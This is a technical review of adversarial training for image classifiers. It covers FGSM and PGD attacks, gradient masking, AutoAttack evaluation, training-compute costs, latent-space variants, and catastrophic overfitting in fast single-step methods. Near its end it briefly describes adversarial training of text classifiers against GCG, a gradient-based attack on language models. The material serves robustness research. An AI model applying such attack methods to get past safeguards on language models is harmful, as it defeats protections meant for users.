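# Adversarial Training in Latent Space: Training Cost, Robustness and Clean Accuracy

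## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to resist inputs altered to make it fail. Researchers developed it mainly on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A change to the pixels that a person would hardly notice can make an otherwise accurate classifier choose the wrong class. The usual remedy is to build such altered pictures during training and train the classifier on them with their correct labels. Building them is slow, so several groups have tried altering numbers inside the network instead of the pixels, a variant called adversarial training in latent space.

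### One image on its way through a classifier

Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has three colour values, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1. ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Its photographs vary in size, and networks typically take a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Tiny ImageNet is between the two in size, with 100,000 training images in 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, consider ImageNet a much harder task than CIFAR-10 and warn that this makes methods hard to compare across datasets.

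The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights (the numbers that training adjusts), adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. The outputs of the layers in the middle are the hidden activations. The last layer produces one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

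$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The loss measures how badly the network did on the image. The usual cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$. Suppose a picture of a cat gets the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for truck. Softmax gives cat a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. The logit margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, is 2. If a change to the picture moves the logits to 2.5, 3 and −1, the margin falls to −0.5, the loss rises to 0.99 and the network's answer changes to dog.

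Training the network involves a backward pass that computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The same backward pass can continue down to the pixels and compute how each colour value affects the loss, which is information that an attacker can use but ordinary training does not need.

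### Adversarial examples and the budget

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, formally define an adversarial example for a correctly classified image $x$ as any valid image $x'$ that the network misclassifies and whose distance from $x$ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. This definition assumes that the budget is small enough for the original label to remain correct, so nobody has to relabel the altered image by hand. Summers and Dinneen (2019) state this assumption explicitly in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*.

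Distance can be measured by the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any single value, or by its L2 norm, which is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In an image with only four values, changing all four by 0.03 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of 0.06, while changing only one value by 0.06 gives 0.06 in both norms. An L2 budget of 0.06 therefore allows both perturbations, but an L-infinity budget of 0.03 allows only the first.

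The usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 0.031, so each colour value can change by at most 8 of its 255 steps. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by the full amount has an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5 at which Croce and Hein test CIFAR-10 models. Results under the two norms are therefore not comparable. Most work uses L-infinity because it allows the widest range of perturbations for a given ε, as You and Lee (2025) point out in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*.

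Real attackers need not stay within these budgets, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the budgets match real threats poorly. They defend using them, arguing that a model that fails under a small, well-defined budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### Finding the perturbation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect of such small changes to the number of inputs. A single unit multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every change raises the sum, which grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With ε = 8/255, 3,072 inputs and an average weight size of 0.05, the sum grows by about 4.8. Random noise of the same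 size would mostly cancel out.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, applies this reasoning to a whole network by treating the loss as if it were linear around the image:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights and $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Each colour value with a nonzero gradient changes by exactly ε, up or down. The method needs only one gradient, but for a deep network it is an approximation because the gradient changes as the image changes.

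Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh at each of them. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, writes the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\infty(x^0,\,\varepsilon)}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

where $x^0$ is the original image, $x^t$ the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ the step size and $f_\theta$ the network. The symbol Π is the projection, which brings an image that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed one. Under L-infinity this amounts to clipping. Say a colour value starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2. From a random starting point of 103, three upward steps lead to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection cuts 109 back to 108. The allowed region stays centred on the original image throughout, since otherwise the perturbation could creep past the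 budget. (The name is slightly misleading, as the attack climbs the loss.) The random start matters as well: Summers and Dinneen note that when the search always begins at the unaltered image, a network can easily become robust at the training points and nowhere else.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, combined attack and training in one objective:

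$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big( \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big)$$

$D$ is the distribution of images and labels, and $S$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and finds the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, as an attacker would. The outer minimisation then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. In practice, the program runs PGD on each small batch of images and takes one ordinary training step on the results. It then computes new perturbations, because the old ones were computed for weights that have since changed. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, and each step adds a forward and a backward pass through the whole network.

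Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of realistic size, so the case for PGD is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They justified the outer step with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold for their networks, and PGD only approximates the worst perturbation, so they also relied on observing that the loss on adversarial examples fell during training.

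The direction of a perturbation matters more than its size. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network trained by Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training on such examples reduced the error to 17.9%, while training on images with random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Raising one tends to lower the other. Unlike clean accuracy, robust accuracy also depends on the attack, as Mądry and colleagues' results for a single CIFAR-10 model show. The budget is 8/255 in every row but the first.

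| Attack on the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, using the model's own gradients | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, own gradients | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, own gradients | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

All these figures are upper limits, because an attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. The budget, ε, matters just as much, and *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) argues that testing at a single ε is incomplete.

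The table mixes two kinds of attack. A white-box attack uses the gradients of the model under test. A transfer attack creates its examples on another model, to which the attacker has full access, and tries them on the target. A third kind, the query-based attack, sends images to the target and uses its outputs, either the scores for each class or, in the hardest case, only the predicted label. According to Carlini and colleagues, robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to the others, but the reverse does not hold.

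### Gradient masking and the limits of a transfer test

White-box attacks are only as good as the gradients they follow. In gradient masking, misleading gradients cause the attack to miss adversarial examples that still exist within the budget, so the model looks robust when it is not.

The scale of the logits alone can make a gradient-based attack fail. Multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than 1 changes no decision, but it pushes the softmax probability of the winning class towards 1. Once that probability rounds to exactly 1, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 model. An attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while their full set of attacks reduced it to 40.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective.

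Adversarial training can itself cause gradient masking. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined an ImageNet classifier trained on single-step adversarial examples. A white-box single-step attack gave an error rate of 26.6%, while the same kind of attack transferred from an undefended network gave 36.3%. The transferred attack used less information about the classifier, so it should not have done better if the classifier's gradients were reliable. Adding a small random step before the white-box attack raised the error rate to 64.8%.

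Athalye and colleagues list this reversal among five warning signs. The other four are that single-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks with an unlimited budget still fail on some images, random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none, and a larger budget does not make an attack more successful. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all five checks and still owe its apparent robustness to masking.

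A transfer attack does not use the target's gradients, so it is good for exposing masking, but it is a poor measure of robustness. In the last row of the table, the model's accuracy is 86.0% on examples made on an ordinary copy and 50.0% on examples made on the model itself, with the same budget and seven steps in both cases. The transferred perturbations were chosen to cause errors in a different network. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same gap on ImageNet after training a classifier partly on images perturbed against other, fixed networks. Its error was 24.2% on clean images and 33.4% under the worst of 20 transferred attacks. However, it was not robust to white-box attacks, which produced error rates close to those of the earlier, masked model.

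The outcome also depends on choices unrelated to the target, so a high score in a transfer test may only mean that the tester picked a poor source model. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, report that perturbations made on adversarially trained models transfer better than those made on standard ones, which fits the 64.2% and 86.0% in the table. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) finds that randomly resizing the images while making the attack, a standard trick for improving transfer, sometimes weakens it.

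### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to make robustness figures depend less on how hard the evaluator tried to break the model. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximizes the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximizes a ratio of logit differences that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the model and uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

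They ran it on 49 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8. One CIFAR-10 model shows why the query-based attack belongs in the set. The three gradient-based attacks left the model's accuracy at 40.0%, 32.3% and 79.3%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had a comparatively small drop, from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%.

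According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark. Its creators, Croce and Hein, call it a minimal test. Its attacks are fixed in advance, and Carlini and colleagues insist that an evaluation should also include attacks designed against the particular defence. This is especially important for methods that work directly on the logits, because changing the logits' scale alone can make a common attack fail.

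### Three meanings of "latent space"

Researchers use "latent space" for any set of values inside a model, and the phrase covers at least three different things in this literature.

"Latent space" can mean the logits. For CIFAR-10, these are the ten numbers at the end of the network, and a method that alters them directly involves none of the earlier layers. There may be no image within the pixel budget that would produce the altered logits.

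Latent space can also mean the hidden activations. A perturbation there passes through only the later layers, and again there may be no allowed picture that produces the perturbed activations.

The third meaning involves a separate model, a generator, which builds an image $x = h(z)$ from a list of numbers $z$, called the image's code. Changing the code always produces an actual image, but it may differ from the original by far more than 8/255 per colour value. Some defences clean up each image before classifying it, in a way that makes the gradients unusable. Athalye and colleagues attack such defences with a change of variable of this form, which avoids the problem by searching over $z$ instead of $x$.

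A budget is harder to set in the first two spaces than in the pixels. Colour values have a fixed range, so 8/255 means the same thing for every network. A change of 1 in the logits, which have no fixed range, may be large in one network and negligible in another that makes identical decisions. Goodfellow and colleagues had the same difficulty with hidden layers in 2014. Networks whose activations had no upper limit ended up with activations so large that the perturbation was tiny by comparison, and they concluded that perturbing the input was usually better. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found the opposite on a network with bounded activations.

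## Why building perturbed images makes training slow

In PGD training, attacking each batch of images takes much more computation than the weight update that follows. A convenient unit of computation is the pass pair, one forward and one backward pass through the whole network for one batch.

### Counting pass pairs

Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass per batch. FGSM training takes two of each, the first to build the perturbed images and the second to train on them. Training with a $K$-step PGD attack takes $K+1$ of each, which is also Summers and Dinneen's count.

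*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a typical CIFAR-10 schedule of 100 epochs (an epoch is one run through the training set) with a 10-step attack. With 128 images per batch, the 50,000 training images make 391 batches per epoch, or 39,100 over the whole run.

| Training | Pass pairs per batch | Pass pairs in 100 epochs | Share due to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
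| Ordinary | 1 | 39,100 | 0% |
| Single-step | 2 | 78,200 | 50% |
| PGD, K = 7 | 8 | 312,800 | 87.5% |
| PGD, K = 10 | 11 | 430,100 | 91% |

This count somewhat overstates the compute an attack takes. During a backward pass, each layer calculates the gradient for its weights and the gradient for its inputs, which the layer below needs. The two calculations are about equal in size. An attack doesn't change the weights, so it needs only the gradient for the inputs. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of compute, an ordinary training step takes 3 and an attack step takes 2. PGD training then takes $2K+3$ units per batch, which is 5.7 times as much as ordinary training for K = 7 and 7.7 times as much for K = 10. Single-step training takes 1.7 times as much as ordinary training.

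Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the factor at 9 for a 10-step attack. Their figure is higher because they train with TRADES, a loss that compares the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed versions of each image. The attack takes 21 units of computation, including one forward pass on the clean image for reference, and the update needs 6 because both versions go through the network. The total is 27 units, compared with 3 for standard training.

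The attack steps also have to run in order. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) points out that each step starts from the perturbation the previous one produced. Extra processors can split up a batch of images, but they cannot start the fifth step before the fourth has finished.

### The size of the input

A single backward pass computes the derivatives for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image together, and it would do the same for the 150,528 values of an ImageNet crop. The size of the input therefore doesn't explain why generating adversarial examples is slow. *Towards Speeding up Adversarial Training in Latent Spaces* (Qian, Shao and colleagues, 2021) attributes the slowness to generating them "in the large input space", which is much larger than the space of ten logits. That explanation would be right for an attack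 that changed each value slightly and reran the network, because each step would then take 3,073 forward passes on CIFAR-10.

Continuing the gradient calculation from the first layer's output to the pixels takes very little computation. Ordinary training already computes the gradient at that output to update the first layer's weights, and one more multiplication by those weights gives the gradient at the pixels. Qian and colleagues train ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10. In the usual CIFAR-10 version of this network, the first layer turns three colour channels into 64 using 3 × 3 filters at 1,024 positions, which takes 3 × 64 × 9 × 1,024, or about 1.8 million, multiplications per image. A forward pass through the whole network takes about 555 million. Continuing to the pixels therefore adds about 0.3% of a forward pass, so an attack that stopped at the first layer's output would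 save almost no computation.

Each pass takes more computation at higher resolution, because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image. An ImageNet crop has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 photograph, so the same convolutional layers would need about 49 times as much computation to process it. But ordinary training slows by the same factor, so the ratio of $K+1$ to 1 stays the same.

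Johnson and Rim's method trains for robustness without computing a gradient at the input. It uses the pattern of active and inactive units in the forward pass to find a few directions to which the network is especially sensitive, and penalises its response to them. On MNIST an epoch took 12.7 seconds, compared with 7.8 seconds for single-step PGD training and about 5.4 for ordinary training. The method was slower because its forward pass takes several times as much computation as a normal one, so avoiding the input gradient saves time only if the replacement does not add similar work elsewhere in the network. The method matched 3-step PGD training on perturbations of up to 2% of the image's L2 length, but was weaker on large ones.

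### The most a latent method can save

A method that alters the logits without using a gradient can take them from the forward pass that ordinary training already runs. It changes a few numbers at the end of that pass, computes the loss and runs the usual backward pass, so it needs one forward and one backward pass per batch. This is the minimum for training that updates the whole network on every batch. The largest possible reduction in compute relative to $K$-step training is therefore $K/(K+1)$, which is 50% for single-step training, 87.5% for 7-step PGD and 91% for 10-step PGD. Under the finer count, which assigns less compute to each attack step, these limits fall to 40%, 82% and 87%.

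Qian and colleagues report a training time on CIFAR-10 of 2.86 minutes for their logit method and 7.63 minutes for FGSM training, a reduction of more than 60%. The logit method skips the attack pass, but that cannot explain the whole reduction.

A method that uses gradients to perturb a hidden layer has less to gain. Suppose that the layers below the perturbation account for a share $s$ of the network's computation. The program can run them once, keep their output and send each attack step through the upper layers only. In units of one forward pass, the cost per batch is then

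$$C = 3 + 2K(1-s)$$

With $s = 0$ this is PGD on the pixels, and as $s$ approaches 1 it approaches ordinary training. Seven steps at $s = 0.5$ take 10 units of computation, against 17 for the same attack on the pixels. With a single step the saving is much smaller, 4 units against 5. If the method perturbs an early layer, or the pixels as well as the hidden layers, the gradient must be computed through nearly the whole network, and training takes about as much computation as FGSM training. A single-step method of this kind cannot be much faster than FGSM training, so it needs to offer better robustness.

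### Why measured times differ from the count

On one graphics card (GPU), Johnson and Rim found that the time for an epoch of PGD training on MNIST was close to a straight line:

$$T(K) \approx 5.4 + 2.65K \text{ seconds}$$

Training with forty attack steps took 110.5 seconds, about 20 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 41 times by the simple count. Each attack step added about half the time of an ordinary epoch, slightly less than the two thirds expected from the finer count.

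The gap between the counted and measured slowdowns was wider in *Ignition Phase* (2025), which reports 19.25 seconds for an ordinary epoch of ResNet-50 and 123.85 seconds with 20-step PGD. The measured slowdown is a factor of 6.4, compared with 21 by the simple count and 14.3 by the finer one. Fixed work probably explains much of the difference. If an attack step takes as long as two forward passes, one forward pass over the training set took about 2.6 seconds, and the forward and backward passes of ordinary training took about 7.8. The remaining 11.4 seconds of the ordinary epoch would have gone to work that isn't repeated at each attack step, such as loading and preparing the images. Removing the attack would save 84% of the time, rather than the 95% implied by the simple count.

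Numerical precision also affects training time. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) describes generating training attacks with 16-bit numbers, which modern GPUs process faster, and using 32-bit numbers for testing. The lower precision may weaken the training attacks, since *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that the same attacks were significantly stronger in 32-bit than in 16-bit.

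Memory is another constraint. The program has to keep each layer's output until the backward pass has used it, which limits the batch size. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) chose a network design with low memory use for some of the experiments in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* so that they could train on larger batches and finish sooner.

The number of epochs can affect training time more than all of this. Qian and colleagues trained for only four epochs on CIFAR-10. Four epochs with 7-step PGD require as many forward and backward passes as 32 ordinary epochs, which is less than a third of an ordinary 100-epoch run. A training time in minutes is therefore hard to interpret without the number of epochs and the accuracy reached.

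### Adversarial training on ImageNet

In 2018 it was unclear whether PGD training was practical on ImageNet. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) estimated that it would take over 1,500 days on one TITAN GPU, and so left it out of its comparison. The same year, Kannan and colleagues presented the first PGD training run on ImageNet, which took about six days on 53 GPUs. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) then used a 30-step attack for 110 epochs on 128 GPUs, with 4,096 images per batch. By the simple count, that is slightly more than a million pass pairs. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* followed the same setup but took longer, partly because it ran additional attacks to choose a separate budget for each image.

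The last column below is the number of GPUs multiplied by the time. The GPUs differ greatly in speed, so this figure is only a rough guide to scale.

| Work | Network | Hardware | Time | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | Inception-v3 | 53 P100 | about 6 days | 318 |
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 128 V100 | 38 hours | 203 |
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 128 V100 | 52 hours | 277 |
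| *Instance adaptive adversarial training* | ResNet-152 | 128 V100 | 94 hours | 501 |
| *Quality Text, Robust Vision* | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 1 A100 | about 10 hours | 0.4 |
| *Quality Text, Robust Vision* | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 4 A100 | about 6 days | 24 |

More computation did not reliably buy more robustness. Kannan and colleagues' model had a white-box accuracy of 3.9% with PGD training alone, in the worst case over several attacks. Xie and colleagues' ResNet-101 reached 49.7% under a 10-step attack with a similar budget, after fewer GPU-days. (Both used targeted attacks, which try to produce one particular wrong class and are easier to resist.)

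The 2025 figures in the table are much lower partly because CLIP, a model that links images with text, had already been trained on other data using a lot of compute. They also exclude the time spent generating image captions for *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, which took up to ten days on two A100s, almost as many GPU-days as training the larger model.

Recent work that trains ordinary classifiers on ImageNet often saves time by shortening the attack. *Generalist++* (2025) uses three PGD steps on ImageNet instead of ten, and *Adaptive Causal Alignment* uses two steps for 50 epochs. Measured in pass pairs, that two-step schedule takes as much computation as 150 ordinary epochs, compared with 3,410 for Xie and colleagues. Text models can still take days of GPU time. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), the most demanding training runs took from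 about 20 hours on one H100 to about 40 hours on four.

### How robustness grows with compute

Bartoldson and colleagues studied what additional computation buys on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial images from generative models, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

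Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, though in the full version $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the artificial images. Increasing $N$ and $D$ shrinks the first two terms but not $E$, so the formula assumes that the loss cannot fall below $E$.

The fit indicated that the previous best model was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point better than the earlier network, which had 267 million weights. The paper's best model reached 73.7% under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%, and took more than $10^{21}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications) to train.

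The long-range forecast is less encouraging. Robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 GPUs. This estimate extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude, so the exact figure is unreliable. Even a latent method that matched PGD training with only the compute of ordinary training would remove only Bartoldson and colleagues' factor of 9, reducing the estimate to about $10^{29}$ FLOPs.

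Part of the ceiling seems to come from the test itself. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 images on which AutoAttack had defeated the best model. Their average accuracy was 90.5%, assuming they would have classified all the other test images correctly. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team concluded that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed their original class. The usual assumption that a change of 8/255 preserves the label therefore fails for about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, at least when the attack targets a very robust model. The panel was small and hardly independent, but the 90.5% figure is strikingly close to the fitted ceiling.

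*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) instead fits AutoAttack accuracy as a straight line in the logarithm of training FLOPs. This fit is reasonable for comparing the training compute of two methods at accuracies they have reached, but it is a poor guide to what happens near 90% because the line has no upper limit.

For language models, the compute needed for adversarial training may look more manageable next to the much larger amount needed for pretraining, the initial training on general text. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much compute it takes to bring an attack's success rate below 10% on text classifiers of eight sizes. On a spam-detection task, this compute grew as the number of weights to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), more slowly than pretraining compute. It fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03%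 for the largest. These runs used GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for harmful changes to the text. When the training used a weaker attack based on random tokens, no model reached the target.

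## Faster methods that still perturb pixels, and their sudden loss of robustness

A latent method also has to compete with faster methods that perturb pixels. Three of these, Free training, YOPO and Fast training, appeared in 2019 and 2020 and greatly reduced the computation adversarial training needs. But a model trained with a single attack step can suddenly lose nearly all of its robustness, and most later work on fast methods tries to prevent this.

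### Free training, YOPO and Fast training

PGD training uses the attack's backward passes only to change the pixels. Free training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, also uses them to update the weights. It runs one forward and one backward pass on a perturbed batch, then updates the weights with the gradient for the weights and the perturbation with the gradient for the pixels. It does this $m$ times on each batch, carrying the perturbation over from one round to the next. To limit the total computation, it goes through the training set $1/m$ times as often. With $m = 8$, ten runs through the data take as many pairs of passes as 80 ordinary epochs. The drawbacks are that every perturbation step uses a gradient computed before the latest weight update, and that the network trains on the same images $m$ times in a row.

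YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once"), by Zhang and colleagues (2019), relies on the fact that the pixels enter the network only through its first layer, $f_0$. The program runs one full pass pair and stores $p$, the gradient of the loss at the first layer's output. It then holds $p$ fixed and takes several small steps using the first layer alone:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\Big(\delta + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \, \langle p, f_0(x+\delta)\rangle\big)\Big)$$

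After a few such steps, it runs another full forward and backward pass to refresh $p$. The inner steps take almost no compute, since the first layer accounts for about 0.3% of a forward pass in ResNet-18. But $p$ goes out of date as the perturbation changes, because the upper layers then receive different inputs. If the first layer is a convolution with no nonlinear function, the gradient in the formula does not depend on $\delta$, so the inner steps amount to one larger step in a fixed direction.

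Fast training, which Wong, Rice and Kolter proposed in 2020, goes back to a single FGSM step but starts it from a random point. It is also called FGSM-RS, for "random start":

$$\eta \sim \text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon), \qquad \delta = \text{clip}\big(\eta + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)),\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon\big)$$

With a budget of 8 and a step of 10, a colour value that starts at +3 and moves up would reach +13, so the program cuts it to +8. One that starts at −7 and moves up ends at +3. The perturbed images therefore lie at varying distances from the original, whereas plain FGSM changes every value by the full 8. The method needs two pass pairs per batch, the same as FGSM training.

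The original results are now mainly of historical interest. Wong and colleagues reported 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 after 6 minutes of training, and 43% on ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 2/255, after 12 hours. By their account, Free training needed 10 hours and 50 hours to match this. Shafahi and colleagues had reported 40% accuracy under PGD on ImageNet after two days of training on four GPUs. Zhang and colleagues claimed accuracy comparable to PGD training in a fifth to a quarter of the GPU time. Much of Fast training's lead over Free training came from general techniques for training networks quickly, which would speed up any method. When Pan and Yao (2026) retrained both on CIFAR-10 under the same conditions in *FastAT Benchmark*, Fast training was only slightly faster, at 1,902 seconds compared with 1,979.

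### How single-step training collapses

In catastrophic overfitting, a network's accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, often within one epoch, while its accuracy under the single-step attack used in training stays high or rises. In a typical case from *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack dropped from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch of FGSM training on CIFAR-10, with no warning in the training loss. Wong and colleagues, who discovered the problem, checked PGD accuracy on training batches and stopped training when it fell. This works, but the checks take time, and stopping early gives up some clean accuracy.

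Multi-step training has a milder problem called robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) describes it as a slow decline in robust accuracy on test images late in training, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps improving. In one of the paper's runs, robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108 of 200. Catastrophic overfitting is abrupt and destroys robustness on the training images too.

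The usual explanation starts from the assumption behind FGSM. If the loss is linear within the budget, then for any allowed perturbation

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) = \nabla_x L(x)^{\top}\delta \;\le\; \varepsilon \,\lVert \nabla_x L(x) \rVert_1$$

and the FGSM perturbation reaches this maximum exactly. PGD could find nothing worse, so training on FGSM examples would be as good as training on PGD examples. Once the loss surface curves, the worst point may lie elsewhere, in another direction or closer to the original image. Single-step training never visits those points. It corrects the network only at the far end of one line, and the network can satisfy it by bending the surface until that end is safe. The bending then makes the next gradient a worse guide, so the next FGSM example is weaker still.

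Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, found this bending in trained networks. A network could classify an image of a dog correctly with no perturbation and with the full FGSM perturbation, but wrongly with only part of it. For each image, they sampled 100 points along the line between the clean and fully perturbed versions. They then measured distortion, the share of images classified correctly at both ends but wrongly somewhere between. In a 200-epoch run of Fast training, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD collapsed. It disappeared around epoch 45, and robustness came back. Soon after epoch 70, distortion returned and robustness collapsed again, both for the rest of the run. Two-step PGD training never showed distortion. The timing is strong evidence that the bending and the collapse are connected,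 but it doesn't establish whether the bending causes the collapse or is only a symptom of it.

Kim and colleagues tried to fix this by testing several points along the line with extra forward passes and training on the nearest one that the network misclassifies. Pan and Yao list this method as SSAT and report that it kept 51.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD but only 38.3% under AutoAttack. Most other single-step methods in their comparison lose 4 to 6 points between these two attacks. SSAT's 13-point drop suggests that PGD was still following misleading gradients, so checking one line per image seems to have left much of the loss surface badly curved.

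### Gradient alignment and N-FGSM

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attacked the curvature directly in 2020. They observed that in a collapsed network the gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy of it are close to perpendicular, whereas for a linear loss the two would be identical. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty on the angle between them:

$$\lambda\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big), \qquad \eta \sim \text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$$

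A network with a low penalty has a nearly linear loss around each training image, which is the condition FGSM needs. Reducing the penalty is slow because it is made of gradients, so the program has to calculate how a gradient at the pixels changes with each weight, which means running a backward pass through another backward pass. In Pan and Yao's experiments, GradAlign took 5,612 seconds on CIFAR-10, almost three times as long as Fast training and 81% as long as PGD training. On Tiny ImageNet it took 35,944 seconds, longer than PGD training.

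GradAlign also fails at larger budgets. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks at 16/255, twice the usual budget, and all three GradAlign runs ended with zero accuracy under PGD. One possible reason is that the penalty compares only two points, and a larger budget leaves more room for the loss surface to curve between and beyond them.

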